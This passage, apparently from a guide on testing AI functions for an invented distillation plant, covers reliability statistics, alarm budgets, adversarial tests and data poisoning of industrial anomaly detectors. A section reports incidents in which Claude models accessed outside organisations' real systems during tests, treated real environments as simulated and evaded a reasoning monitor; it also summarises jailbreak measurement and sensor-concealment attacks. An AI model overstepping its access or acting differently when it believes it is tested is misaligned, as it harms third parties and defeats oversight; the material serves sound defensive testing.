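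Simulator results can badly mislead a buyer. In an earlier experiment, *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data*, Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues (2024) ranked 22 methods on a small real column, which ran on water for 30 days, and compared the result with their ranking on the simulator. The simulator's best method came 10th on the real column and its second-best came 21st. The best method on the real column had come 21st on the simulator. The correlation between the two rankings works out at about −0.16, so choosing a method by its simulator ranking would have been no better than choosing at random.

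Blakely suggests that the order was more stable in the later experiment because it used the same disturbances on both processes, whereas the two benchmarks compared one plant's faults with another's. This explanation is plausible but untested. The benchmarks' scores are also not directly comparable with the percentages above, because their measures don't fix the number of false alarms in advance.

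Part of the gap probably comes from the simulated data. According to *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), the Tennessee Eastman data are essentially deterministic even with added noise, which makes them "considerably better behaved than real process data". An owner with few recorded faults could at least try a detector on public data from real plants before buying it. *NoBOOM*, a collection of such data, includes labelled records from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

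### Working out the alarm budget

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can still give operators many false alarms if it makes decisions often. If each flagged sample counts as an alarm, the number of false alarms a day is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of normal samples a day.

| Time between samples | Samples a day | False alarms a day at 0.1% | False alarms a day at 1% |
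|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 | 864 |
| 30 seconds (Blakely's interval) | 2,880 | 2.9 | 29 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

The owner should set the acceptable false-positive rate from the number of false alarms operators can handle. If they can handle two a day, a detector that checks every second needs a false-positive rate of about 0.002%. The daily limit applies to all the detectors in the control room combined, and ten detectors that each raise 1.4 false alarms a day produce 14 in total.

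Alarm software often groups flagged samples, so a minute of unusual but harmless readings could produce 60 flagged samples but only one alarm. The plant might also require five flagged samples in a row before sounding an alarm. This would remove isolated errors, but it would also delay real warnings and could miss a disturbance that comes and goes. Testers should therefore measure both false alarms and missed disturbances with the final alarm rule in place.

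A detector that flags only a small share of samples during a disturbance can still be useful. With samples every 30 seconds, a disturbance that lasts an hour covers 120 samples. A detector that flags 10% of them raises 12 flags in that hour, when normal operation would produce about one every eight hours. An operator might well notice the increase, but a two-minute disturbance could pass without a flag.

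### What a simulator may decide

The evidence supports using a simulator to reject candidates and narrow the choice, but not to set alarm thresholds or estimate performance at the plant.

| Decision | Is the simulator enough? | What plant data must add |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a function that fails | Usually, once an engineer has ruled out an error in the simulator | Nothing, unless the supplier disputes the result |
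| Shortlist detectors | Yes, separately for each hazard | A comparison of the shortlisted detectors |
| Set the alarm threshold | No | Normal records from every operating mode |
| State a detection rate in the approval | No | The same disturbances in copies of plant records |
| Judge whether a setpoint is harmful | Only after checking the simulator against the column | Recorded pressures under similar conditions |

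Altering copies of plant records, as Blakely did, is a good compromise for testing detectors. It keeps the plant's real noise and irregularities in the test data without touching its equipment. Records don't change in response to an optimiser's actions, so the optimiser's owner still needs a simulator and has to know how large the simulator's errors can be.

At the invented plant, engineers ran the recorded steam flow, feed and cooling-water temperature from 30 hot afternoons through the simulator and compared the simulated peak pressures with the real ones. On the worst afternoon, the real peak was 0.08 bar higher than the simulated one. A recommendation that produces a peak of 1.74 bar on the simulator could therefore produce 1.82 bar on the column, above the 1.8 bar alarm limit. The engineers lowered the simulator's pass limit to 1.72 bar before testing the optimiser.

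That margin is still uncertain, because the plant has few records close to the alarm limit and the simulator may be less accurate there. The engineers also repeated the tests with the simulated condenser's capacity reduced by 10%, to represent deposits. Such variations matter even more if the supplier trained the optimiser on the same simulator, because the optimiser may have learned to rely on the simulator's errors, which would improve its results in tests on that simulator.

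Plant data also have to settle any claim about savings, as the live trial at the German research factory showed.

### Isolation and test recognition in AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act through software tools, such as by querying a database or running commands. If a simulated plant has an overlooked connection to a real one, an agent under test may use that connection.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

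The same mistake at a plant could give a test agent a route to a live controller. Before each test, an engineer should try to reach the live controllers, the historian and the internet from inside the test environment, and start the test only if every attempt fails. The environment should contain no working passwords for live systems, and someone should watch its outgoing traffic and be able to cut the connection. The agent also needs a list of the systems it may access and a way to abort its task. In one of the four incidents, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort.

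Isolating a test protects other systems, but it does not ensure that the agent behaves as it would in use. An agent that recognises a test may be unusually careful because it expects someone to check its work, or reckless because it assumes that nothing is real.

Anthropic found it hard to tell what its models believed about their surroundings. In the most serious incident, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran the incident with stronger evidence, the model still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first accepted the models' stated belief that their surroundings were simulated as an explanation, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

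In a simulated version of that incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real environments, and a plant owner should treat both good and bad results from a simulated plant with the same caution.

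An owner can partly measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on whether the plant seems real by running the same task in several versions that differ only in how real they look. If the behaviour changes substantially, results from the simulated plant are a poor basis for approval. Shadow mode removes many of the clues that a plant is simulated, because the readings are real, but the agent may still notice that its actions have no effect. Testers should also judge the agent mainly by its actions. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

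## How much testing supports how strong a claim

The invented optimiser made 8,640 recommendations during its 60 days in shadow mode, and none was harmful. It could still make harmful ones, because a fault that occurs once in 50,000 recommendations would probably not have appeared in that time. A clean run gives the owner an upper bound on the failure rate, and the bound depends heavily on how many of the recommendations count as separate tests.

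### The bound from a test with no failures

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failing, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

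p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. The owner can then claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. "95% confidence" describes the method, which gives too low a bound in at most 5% of cases. It does not mean that this optimiser has a 95% chance of being under the bound, which would also require a judgement, made before the test, of how likely the optimiser was to fail.

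With 8,640 independent trials, the bound is 0.035% per recommendation, or about one harmful recommendation every 20 days at 144 recommendations a day. The same rule applies to calendar time. To claim an average of at most one failure per year, the owner needs three years without a failure.

The table applies the rule to the limits that the owner derived from the trip's design.

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Clean recommendations needed | Time at 144 a day |
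|---|---|---|
| At most one harmful recommendation in 20 days | 8,640 | 60 days |
| At most one a year (advisory use, operators accept 10%) | 158,000 | 3 years |
| At most one in 3 years (advisory use, operators accept 30%) | 473,000 | 9 years |
| At most one in 10 years (autonomous use) | 1.58 million | 30 years |

The shadow-mode result is therefore about 18 times too weak to support even the loosest of the owner's limits. The optimiser could not have produced a stronger result in 60 days.

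### Why 8,640 recommendations may be only 40 trials

If only the 40 operating episodes within those 60 days are independent, n is 40 and the bound rises to 7.2% per episode.

The right choice of n depends on what would cause a failure. If harmful recommendations came from brief, unrelated glitches, such as a corrupted message that affects one reading, each recommendation would be a separate chance to fail, and 8,640 would be a fair value for n. But a learned model is more likely to fail under a particular combination of conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how inputs can drift into, and stay in, a "failure region", a set of inputs that the software handles wrongly. For the optimiser, such a region might be warm cooling water combined with a high feed rate. Most recommendations made on an afternoon in that region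 would be harmful. None would be harmful on a cool day, so another 100 recommendations that day would add almost nothing to the evidence.

The two bounds are closer in calendar time than they look. An episode lasts a day and a half on average, so 7.2% per episode is about one bad episode every three weeks. On the first reading, the operator might face one harmful recommendation in three weeks. On the second, the operator might face a whole episode of them, and an average episode contains 216 recommendations. An operator who accepts 30% of wrong recommendations, and judges each one independently, has a 97% chance of accepting at least one of the first 10.

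Even 40 may be too high a count, because all the episodes came from the same two months and the same state of the condenser. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If four of the 40 episodes combined warm water with a high feed rate, the bound for that combination is 53%, which is too weak to be useful. An owner who cares most about August should therefore calculate the bound separately for each important operating mode.

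### A rate estimated from 20 decisions

When a test does produce failures, the owner can calculate a range for the failure rate. In the operator trial on the training simulator, operators accepted 6 of 20 staged wrong recommendations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54% for the acceptance rate. If the true rate were 12%, operators would accept six or more of the 20 only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 54%, they would accept six or fewer about as rarely.

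At 12%, the limit on harmful recommendations in advisory use is about one in 62,000, and at 54% it is about one in 285,000. A cautious owner would plan for one in 285,000 or run a larger trial.

The interval also assumes that the 20 decisions are independent. If five operators made four decisions each, and one of them accepted everything, the results would reflect that operator's behaviour more than the group's. The true uncertainty would then be greater than calculated, and adding operators would reduce it more than adding decisions by the same five.

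### Where testing alone runs out

The owner would need about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years, to show that an AI function has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the rate at which SIL 1 begins. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates this requirement and the stricter ones. Each tenfold improvement in the claimed rate takes 10 times as long to demonstrate, so demonstrating the rate at which SIL 2 begins would take more than 300 years. Ten identical columns running together would reduce the 34 years to 3.4, but few owners have ten, and evidence from a column with a different condenser may not apply.

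The calculation also depends on conditions that are difficult to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood say that testers must detect every failure, and that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. They describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Testing only with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours the software ran without failure.

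Two papers published in 1993 explained why better statistics would not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing useful about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

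The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run without failure for as long again as it already has. After 60 clean days, the optimiser would have an even chance of another 60, but a 14% chance of a clean year after that initial period. An observer who wanted even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand would essentially have to start the test already believing the program would run that long.

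Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less, because the faults that appear most often tend to be removed first. In one command and control system, the total test time between the 40th and 130th failures grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A supplier's good record also supports only a modest claim. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the supplier, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. A supplier with eight successful optimisers would therefore have a 90% chance of success with the ninth, if the projects were similar enough to compare.

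Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They included industrial-plant control among the applications that concerned them. For a system allowed to fail in one in a billion 10-hour missions, they calculated that testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure.

They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An owner should expect the same problem with two optimisers trained on the same historian, since both would lack data from the same hot afternoons.

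Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, a slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. The optimiser seems to fit. If a computer takes a tenth of a second to simulate and check each recommendation, it can finish the 1.58 million in the last row of the table in about 44 hours. But 30 simulated years that repeat the same two years of weather and feed records 15 times still contain only two years of conditions. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the main doubts then shift to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output was correct. The column's oracle is a simulator that underestimated the peak pressure on one afternoon by 0.08 bar.

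Neither paper is an argument against testing. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Their original paper also suggests designing the plant so that it does not need extremely reliable software. Avoiding that need is the best reason to keep the column's trip independent of the optimiser.

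### Using evidence from before the test

The most developed reply to these arguments is conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. A complete prior is hard to justify, because few people can defend a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the least favourable result among all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

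Suppose the owner has prior confidence θ that the optimiser meets an engineering target ε, and wants to claim that its failure probability is no higher than a looser limit b. After n independent trials without failure, the lowest justifiable confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a good optimiser only just meets the target, and a bad one is only just worse than the limit. A bad optimiser this close to the limit is more likely to pass the test than any other bad one.

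For the column, let the limit be one harmful recommendation a year and the target one in 10 years.

| Prior confidence in the target | Confidence in the limit after 60 clean days | Clean operation needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 3.3 years |
| 75% | 78% | 2.1 years |
| 90% | 91% | 10 months |
| 95% | 96% | None |

An owner who starts at 90% can finish in 10 months instead of three years, but one who starts at 50% gains nothing over the simple bound. In every row, the 60 days of shadow mode barely change the result. Most of the final confidence comes from the prior, so a reviewer should first ask what justifies it. Replay, simulation and experience with similar columns could all help justify the prior, as long as the owner does not count the same tests among the n trials as well.

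Salako and Muhammad (2025), who support the method, acknowledge in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a claim of very high reliability will need partial beliefs that strongly influence the result. They also show how much an unexamined prior can reduce the testing that appears necessary. To claim a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor whose prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without failure. A conservative assessor who accepts only the probabilities this prior gives to three broad ranges needs 46,861.

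The formula also assumes that test results are independent, which is doubtful for the column. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign some probability to the possibility that results cluster. In one of their examples, a growing run of successes first raises confidence and eventually lowers it. This can be reasonable, because an assessor would also see a very long clean run if the tests were unusually easy or the oracle was missing failures. Confidence does not fall this way if the software might contain no faults. Salako and Zhao allow for that possibility in a simple nuclear protection system, but not in autonomous vehicles that rely on machine learning, and a learned optimiser is more like the vehicles.

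A single failure can greatly reduce the confidence that testing supports. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Under one set of prior beliefs, no amount of later success restores 95% confidence after one failure of a known type. Confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence that neither type of failure is vanishingly rare. An assessor who knows only the total number of failures may wrongly conclude that recovery is easy. The owner of the column should therefore record the type of each failure as well as the count, for example a recommendation for too much steam or a failure to cut steam as the water warmed.

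These results hold only until a significant software update or change in operating conditions. If the supplier retrains the optimiser after eight months without failure, the owner cannot simply add two more months and claim ten. Some extensions of the method carry evidence over to a new version, but they need grounds for confidence in the change, such as reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one.

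### Why an attack success rate is not a failure rate

Suppose the adversarial testers try 24 scenarios against the optimiser on the simulator, and three produce a harmful recommendation. Entering that 12.5% in the risk assessment as the chance of failure would be a mistake, because the testers chose the scenarios. With the same three failures and an equally vulnerable optimiser, the figure would have been 25% if they had left out 12 scenarios that looked unlikely to cause a failure, or about 6% if they had added 24 harmless variations.

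An attacker who knows one of the three scenarios that work, and has the access that scenario requires, will use it at a time that suits them rather than pick at random from the testers' list. Their chance of success may be close to 100%, while someone without that access has no chance by that route. How often anyone tries depends on motives and opportunities that a test of the optimiser does not measure.

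The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines success rates for "jailbreaks", which are attempts to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse. It describes a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 responses to choose from for each request and the second had one. In the paper's own experiment, repeating each harmful request 50 times without a jailbreak produced at least one success for 83% of the requests.

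Errors in judging the results can also change the measured success rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attackers can mislead each of two systems in 50% of cases. An automated judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the balance of false positives and false negatives differs, so the measured rates average 60% and 46%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging harm on identical outputs and found that the choice of judge and cut-off could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. On the column, the simulator's output determines whether an attack counts as successful. If the simulator underestimates pressure at high feed rates, the testers will miss successful attacks there.

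A search that finds nothing does not give a failure rate. After 300 failed attacks, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1%, but only for further trials drawn in the same way as the first 300. If the testers drew sensor errors at random from a defined range, they could claim that less than 1% of that range is harmful. This does not put an attacker's chance of success below 1%, because an attacker would look for the harmful errors instead of drawing at random.

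One reproducible failure still proves that the weakness exists, which is enough to fail the owner's criterion for adversarial tests. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recognise that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof" without measuring anything. For each of the three failures, the testers should report the access and knowledge needed to cause it, the conditions in which it occurred and the highest pressure it would have caused. They should also check whether the three share a cause, since one repair may then fix them all.

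For the 21 scenarios that did not work, the report should show how hard the testers searched by stating how many variations they tried, how long they spent, whether an automated search chose the inputs, and whether they had a copy of the model. Two weeks of automated search with a full copy of the model is much better evidence of resistance than an afternoon of hand-picked readings, even though both could end with the same number of unsuccessful scenarios.

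The failure count is useful for checking a repair, provided the scenarios, the number of attempts and the judge stay the same. If the count falls from three to none, the repair has stopped the attacks the testers already knew. The engineers who made the repair had probably seen those attacks, so the testers need to search again for new ones.

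## Adversarial testing of sensor data, training data and model files

The testers at the invented plant drew their 24 scenarios from a list of places where an attacker could interfere with the optimiser. Without a list, testers tend to focus on false sensor readings, which are easy to simulate, and may never look at the training data or the supplier's updates. The list below suits models that detect faults, make forecasts or recommend settings. Language models need further tests, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text they read.

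| Where the attacker acts | Access assumed | Test condition | What counts as failure | Defence under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live measurements | One or more sensors | False values within the normal range, singly and in linked groups | A harmful recommendation, or a fault that the detector misses but would catch with true readings | Comparisons between related sensors |
| Communications | The route from the sensors to the model | Readings altered on the way, or genuine readings that arrive late, repeated or out of order | As above, or the model treats an old reading as current | Time stamps, limits on the age of data, fallback |
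| Stored and training data | The historian, or the files used for retraining | A copy of the model, retrained on records with a known share of bad data | The copy misses more faults, or gives more harmful advice, than an agreed margin allows | Screening of records, comparison with an earlier model |
| Model files and settings | The server or storage | An altered model, alarm threshold or clamp setting | The altered version runs, or nobody notices the change | Digital signatures, access control, a record of approved settings |
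| Supplier updates | The supplier's update route | An update that installs normally but performs worse in one operating mode | The update goes live without passing the owner's tests | Retesting, staged release, return to the previous version |

Genuine readings can cause harm if they arrive at the wrong time. If the morning's cooling-water temperature reaches the optimiser in the afternoon, a check on the value alone will not detect the delay. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that two well-known lines of research on false process readings did not address the timing of those readings.

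To test model files, testers first check whether the server will run an altered file. They then run the altered file on a simulator to find out what it would do if the server failed to reject it. A digital signature reveals whether a file has changed since the supplier issued it, so it should stop an outsider's file, but it does not stop a bad update that the supplier has signed. The owner therefore has to rerun the behaviour tests on every update, including the hot-weather cases, even if the update arrives in March.

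Testers should repeat these conditions in abnormal process states, such as a change of product, a switch between pumps or the recovery from an upset. Linked readings can briefly disagree at such times even without an attack, so engineers may loosen a check to avoid false alarms, and operators expect odd readings. An attack that would be obvious in steady operation can therefore go unnoticed during a disturbance, so testers need to run the same disturbance with and without the attack. On the column, they should also check that the optimiser stays off during start-up even if false readings make start-up look like normal operation.

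### Why false readings have to agree with the others

Physical processes link the sensor readings in a plant. If more steam enters the column, more vapour reaches the condenser, and the cooling water leaves warmer. An attacker who falsifies one of these readings leaves the others unchanged, and the disagreement can reveal the attack. A convincing false reading therefore has to be plausible in itself and agree with the readings the attacker cannot alter.

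Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested how well an attacker who is already disturbing a water network can hide the disturbance by altering the readings sent to an autoencoder. On a simulated network, replaying old, normal readings hid it completely when the attacker could replace all 43 signals. Replaying fewer than about 40 usually made the detector flag more of the attack than it had without any concealment, because the old readings disagreed with the live ones. One exception was replaying only the signals from one controller, which reduced detection from 60% of attack readings to 36%.

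Attackers needed to control far fewer readings when they adjusted them to fit the rest. On WADI, a real water-distribution network built for research in Singapore, an attacker who knew the detector exactly reduced detection from 68% to 12% by altering 4 of 82 sensors. An attacker who knew only what normal readings looked like still reduced it to 36% by altering the sensors on one controller. In a live trial on WADI, the detector detected four of five disturbances without concealment and none when the attacker could alter every reading.

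In a follow-up, *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested whether detectors that learn from data learn the physics. They replaced sensor readings with patterns that no running plant would produce, such as every sensor frozen at its average. Three of the four published detectors missed at least some of these patterns, although a person looking at the readings would have noticed them. The frozen signals reduced one detector's detection rate from 47% of attack readings to 0.05%, because the system appeared to have stopped and none of the detector's rules applied.

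The same paper distinguishes three properties that testers can break one at a time to see which of them a defence checks:

- **Spatial consistency:** the sensors agree with each other at a given moment. The yard thermometer that reads nine degrees low breaks this.
- **Temporal consistency:** each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones. A frozen thermometer breaks this as the day warms up.
- **Statistical properties:** a signal has its usual average and amount of noise.

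The fourth detector used both spatial and temporal information and caught the frozen and random signals, but not a full replay. When the researchers removed either kind of information, it missed at least one of these artificial patterns. This supports checking both, although the detector handled only three simulated sensors.

More recent work uses explicit physical relations to detect attacks. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) had a language model propose these relations for a simulated water network, such as the link between a pump's flow and the pressure rise across it. The language model tested each relation on normal data and then submitted a fixed set of about twenty, which ran as a detector without the language model. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the relations, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.878 on the test attacks, compared with 0.504 for the best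 of six conventional detectors.

The difference was largest for four attacks that concealed their effects. The physical checks kept the alarm on for 82% to 99% of each attack, while no conventional detector did so for more than 36%. In one case, replayed readings from a pumping station did not match live pressures at the next station.

One attack set off every detector, including the physical checks, only briefly. It altered a tank level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the detector stayed in its normal range. An owner should therefore trace which copy of a reading each check uses. A check on the historian's copy may not protect an optimiser that receives its data by another route. The attacks came from a competition held years earlier, so nobody had designed them to evade these checks.

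### Contaminated training data

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) pointed out that regularly retraining a plant's models gives an attacker a second opportunity. If records of an attack enter the training data as normal operation, the next version of a detector may treat a similar attack as normal. This can also happen by accident, for example when somebody labels the wrong hour. An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), suggested that neural detectors for industrial processes were more robust to poisoning than models that classify images or malware. Newer evidence shows that this robustness differs greatly between detectors.

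Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 detectors on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research. The data contain 449,919 samples of 44 signals, and 12% of the samples come from attacks. Each detector learned only from samples labelled as normal. The researchers contaminated this training data in three ways:

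- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack samples, labelled as normal.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack samples closest to the average normal sample.
- **Feature noise** adds small random errors to some of the normal samples.

The contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. At one sample a second, 1% of the full training set is about 46 minutes of attack data. The data used to set alarm thresholds and to test the detectors stayed clean. With three repeats of every combination, the experiment took 396 contaminated training runs and 33 clean ones.

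| Detector | How it judges a sample | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 | F1 that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs sequences of 30 samples | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Compares how crowded its neighbourhood is | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | Compares angles to nearby training samples | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
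| Autoencoder | Reconstructs single samples | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | Draws a boundary around normal samples | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Checks the fit to the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histogram-based score (HBOS) | Checks how rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
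| Cluster-based outlier factor (CBLOF) | Measures the distance to groups of samples | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest (IForest) | Counts the random splits needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Measures the distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

Clean scores did not predict robustness. The five detectors with the best clean scores suffered the five largest losses, while SVM, PCA, HBOS and IForest held up well. An owner who bought the detector with the highest clean score would have seen it lose half its F1 score when random injection added 1% of attack samples. At the same injection level, LOF fell from 0.876 to 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335 and ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305.

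The damage makes sense for LOF, KNN and ABOD because they judge a sample by its nearest neighbours. A few attack samples labelled as normal give later attack samples close neighbours that are treated as normal. PCA and HBOS summarise the whole training set, so a small addition changes them less. The plain autoencoder's score fell more gradually, to about 0.566 with 10% random injection.

Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low levels but severe for LOF, KNN and ABOD at 10%. Feature noise had little effect, but the researchers tried only one size of random noise, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a steady error, such as a thermometer that always reads low.

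A robust detector can still perform poorly. IForest's performance did not drop, but it missed 42% of attack samples even with clean training data. Ozbek and colleagues favour PCA and SVM as a compromise, partly because both train in seconds. Their recommendation is reasonable for this experiment, but it rests on one dataset, and they tuned some detectors much more than others.

The researchers' data split may exaggerate the largest losses. For most detectors, they assigned individual samples to training and testing at random, so an injected sample and a test sample could come from the same attack, seconds apart. For the LSTM autoencoder, the injected samples probably included some from the test period itself. The results therefore show what can happen when an attack recurs after its traces have entered the training data, and the effect might be smaller for a new kind of attack.

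The good results may be optimistic too, because nobody designed the contamination to defeat a particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors in particular. An owner considering a PCA-based detector should have testers attempt such poisoning before relying on it.

Physical relations can also help screen training data. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) studied plants that train a shared detector without exchanging their data. A plant's contribution is added to the shared model only after a check that its training data obey physical relations, such as that a stopped pump moves no water. The check rejected none of 25 honest data sets.

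Its protection depends on what the plant measures. On SWaT, five relations covered 12 of 35 known attacks, and nine covered 20. On WADI, where some water consumption is unmetered, seven relations covered only 3 of 14. On data from a boiler and steam turbine, the method found so few useful relations that the check accepted everything.

Checking nine relations on SWaT reduced the damage by 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%) against an attacker who knew the relations and adjusted the poisoned data to satisfy them. The adjustment alone accounted for 55%, because it weakened the poisoning. Data made by joining genuine records from different periods still passed the check. Normal switching of pumps and valves can also break the relations briefly, so the check has to tolerate a few violations.

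An owner can run a smaller version of these experiments before allowing any retraining. Testers add known bad records to a copy of the data, check whether the screening catches them, retrain a copy of the model and measure the damage. They should compare the result with the originally approved model as well as the latest one. Otherwise, the gradual poisoning that Ndiaye and colleagues demonstrated could look like a series of harmless changes.

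### Planning the search

**Fixed scenarios or adaptive search.** Fixed scenarios, such as Blakely's disturbances, are repeatable, so they suit comparisons between suppliers and checks after a repair. In an adaptive search, the testers or their software use each result to choose the next attempt, which is closer to what a capable attacker would do. In the experiment by Nijsse and colleagues, the nine-relation check accepted 3 of 60 batches of replayed attack data, but it accepted 38 after the attacker adjusted the data to fit the relations. An owner should start with fixed scenarios and then spend most of the search time on the scenarios that came close to causing harm.

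A full copy of the model does not always give testers a large advantage over an outsider. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors. Attackers with full knowledge shifted the model's output by a median of 0.155 standardised units, while those who built substitute models of the same type shifted it by between 0.058 and 0.156. Limited knowledge therefore reduced the effect by anywhere from nothing to about three-fifths, so an owner should not treat keeping the model secret as a strong defence.

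A rig with 17 sensors has 3,213 groups of one to four sensors, too many to examine closely, so testers need to choose which to try first. Chebolu and colleagues ranked the groups by how little evidence an attack would show the detector for each unit of harm. They counted a real failure when the model reported a component as healthier than it was and no alarm sounded. Ten checks in this order found a median of four real failures, while random order found none. Ranking by how strongly the sensors affected the model's output also found four, so testers could reasonably start with that simpler method.

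**Internal or independent testers.** The plant's engineers know the process and the supplier knows the model, but both may want the project to go ahead. Palindrome Technologies, which sells independent testing, argues that such testing finds weaknesses that the supplier's own demonstrations miss. An owner could have independent testers choose the scenarios and judge the results, while a process engineer advises on what is physically possible. The supplier should answer questions but not select the scenarios.

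The owner needs to set a stopping rule before the search begins, because testers can always try one more variation. At the invented plant, the testers had to complete all 24 scenarios and then continue an automated search until three working days had passed without finding a new way to cause harm. The first harmful result was enough to fail the test, but they continued because the engineers needed to know about the other weaknesses before designing a repair.

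### How a campaign can mislead

Some test inputs could never occur in practice. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tables of data, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which inputs an attacker could change. It cites one study in which up to 99% of the generated samples broke real-world constraints. One of the adjusted batches in the experiment by Nijsse and colleagues contained a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour, which satisfied the relations but would fail a simple range check.

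Impossible inputs can make a model look weaker than it is, if they cause failures that the plant's other checks would prevent, and can make a detector look stronger than it is, if they are all it catches. Testers should therefore run the whole AI function with its input checks switched on, and have a process engineer review each finding.

Testers should still keep some impossible inputs and report them separately, as tests of the input checks, because Erba and Tippenhauer found detectors that missed such signals. The rules for what is possible can also be wrong, which can lead to wrong estimates of robustness, according to *CaFA* (2025).

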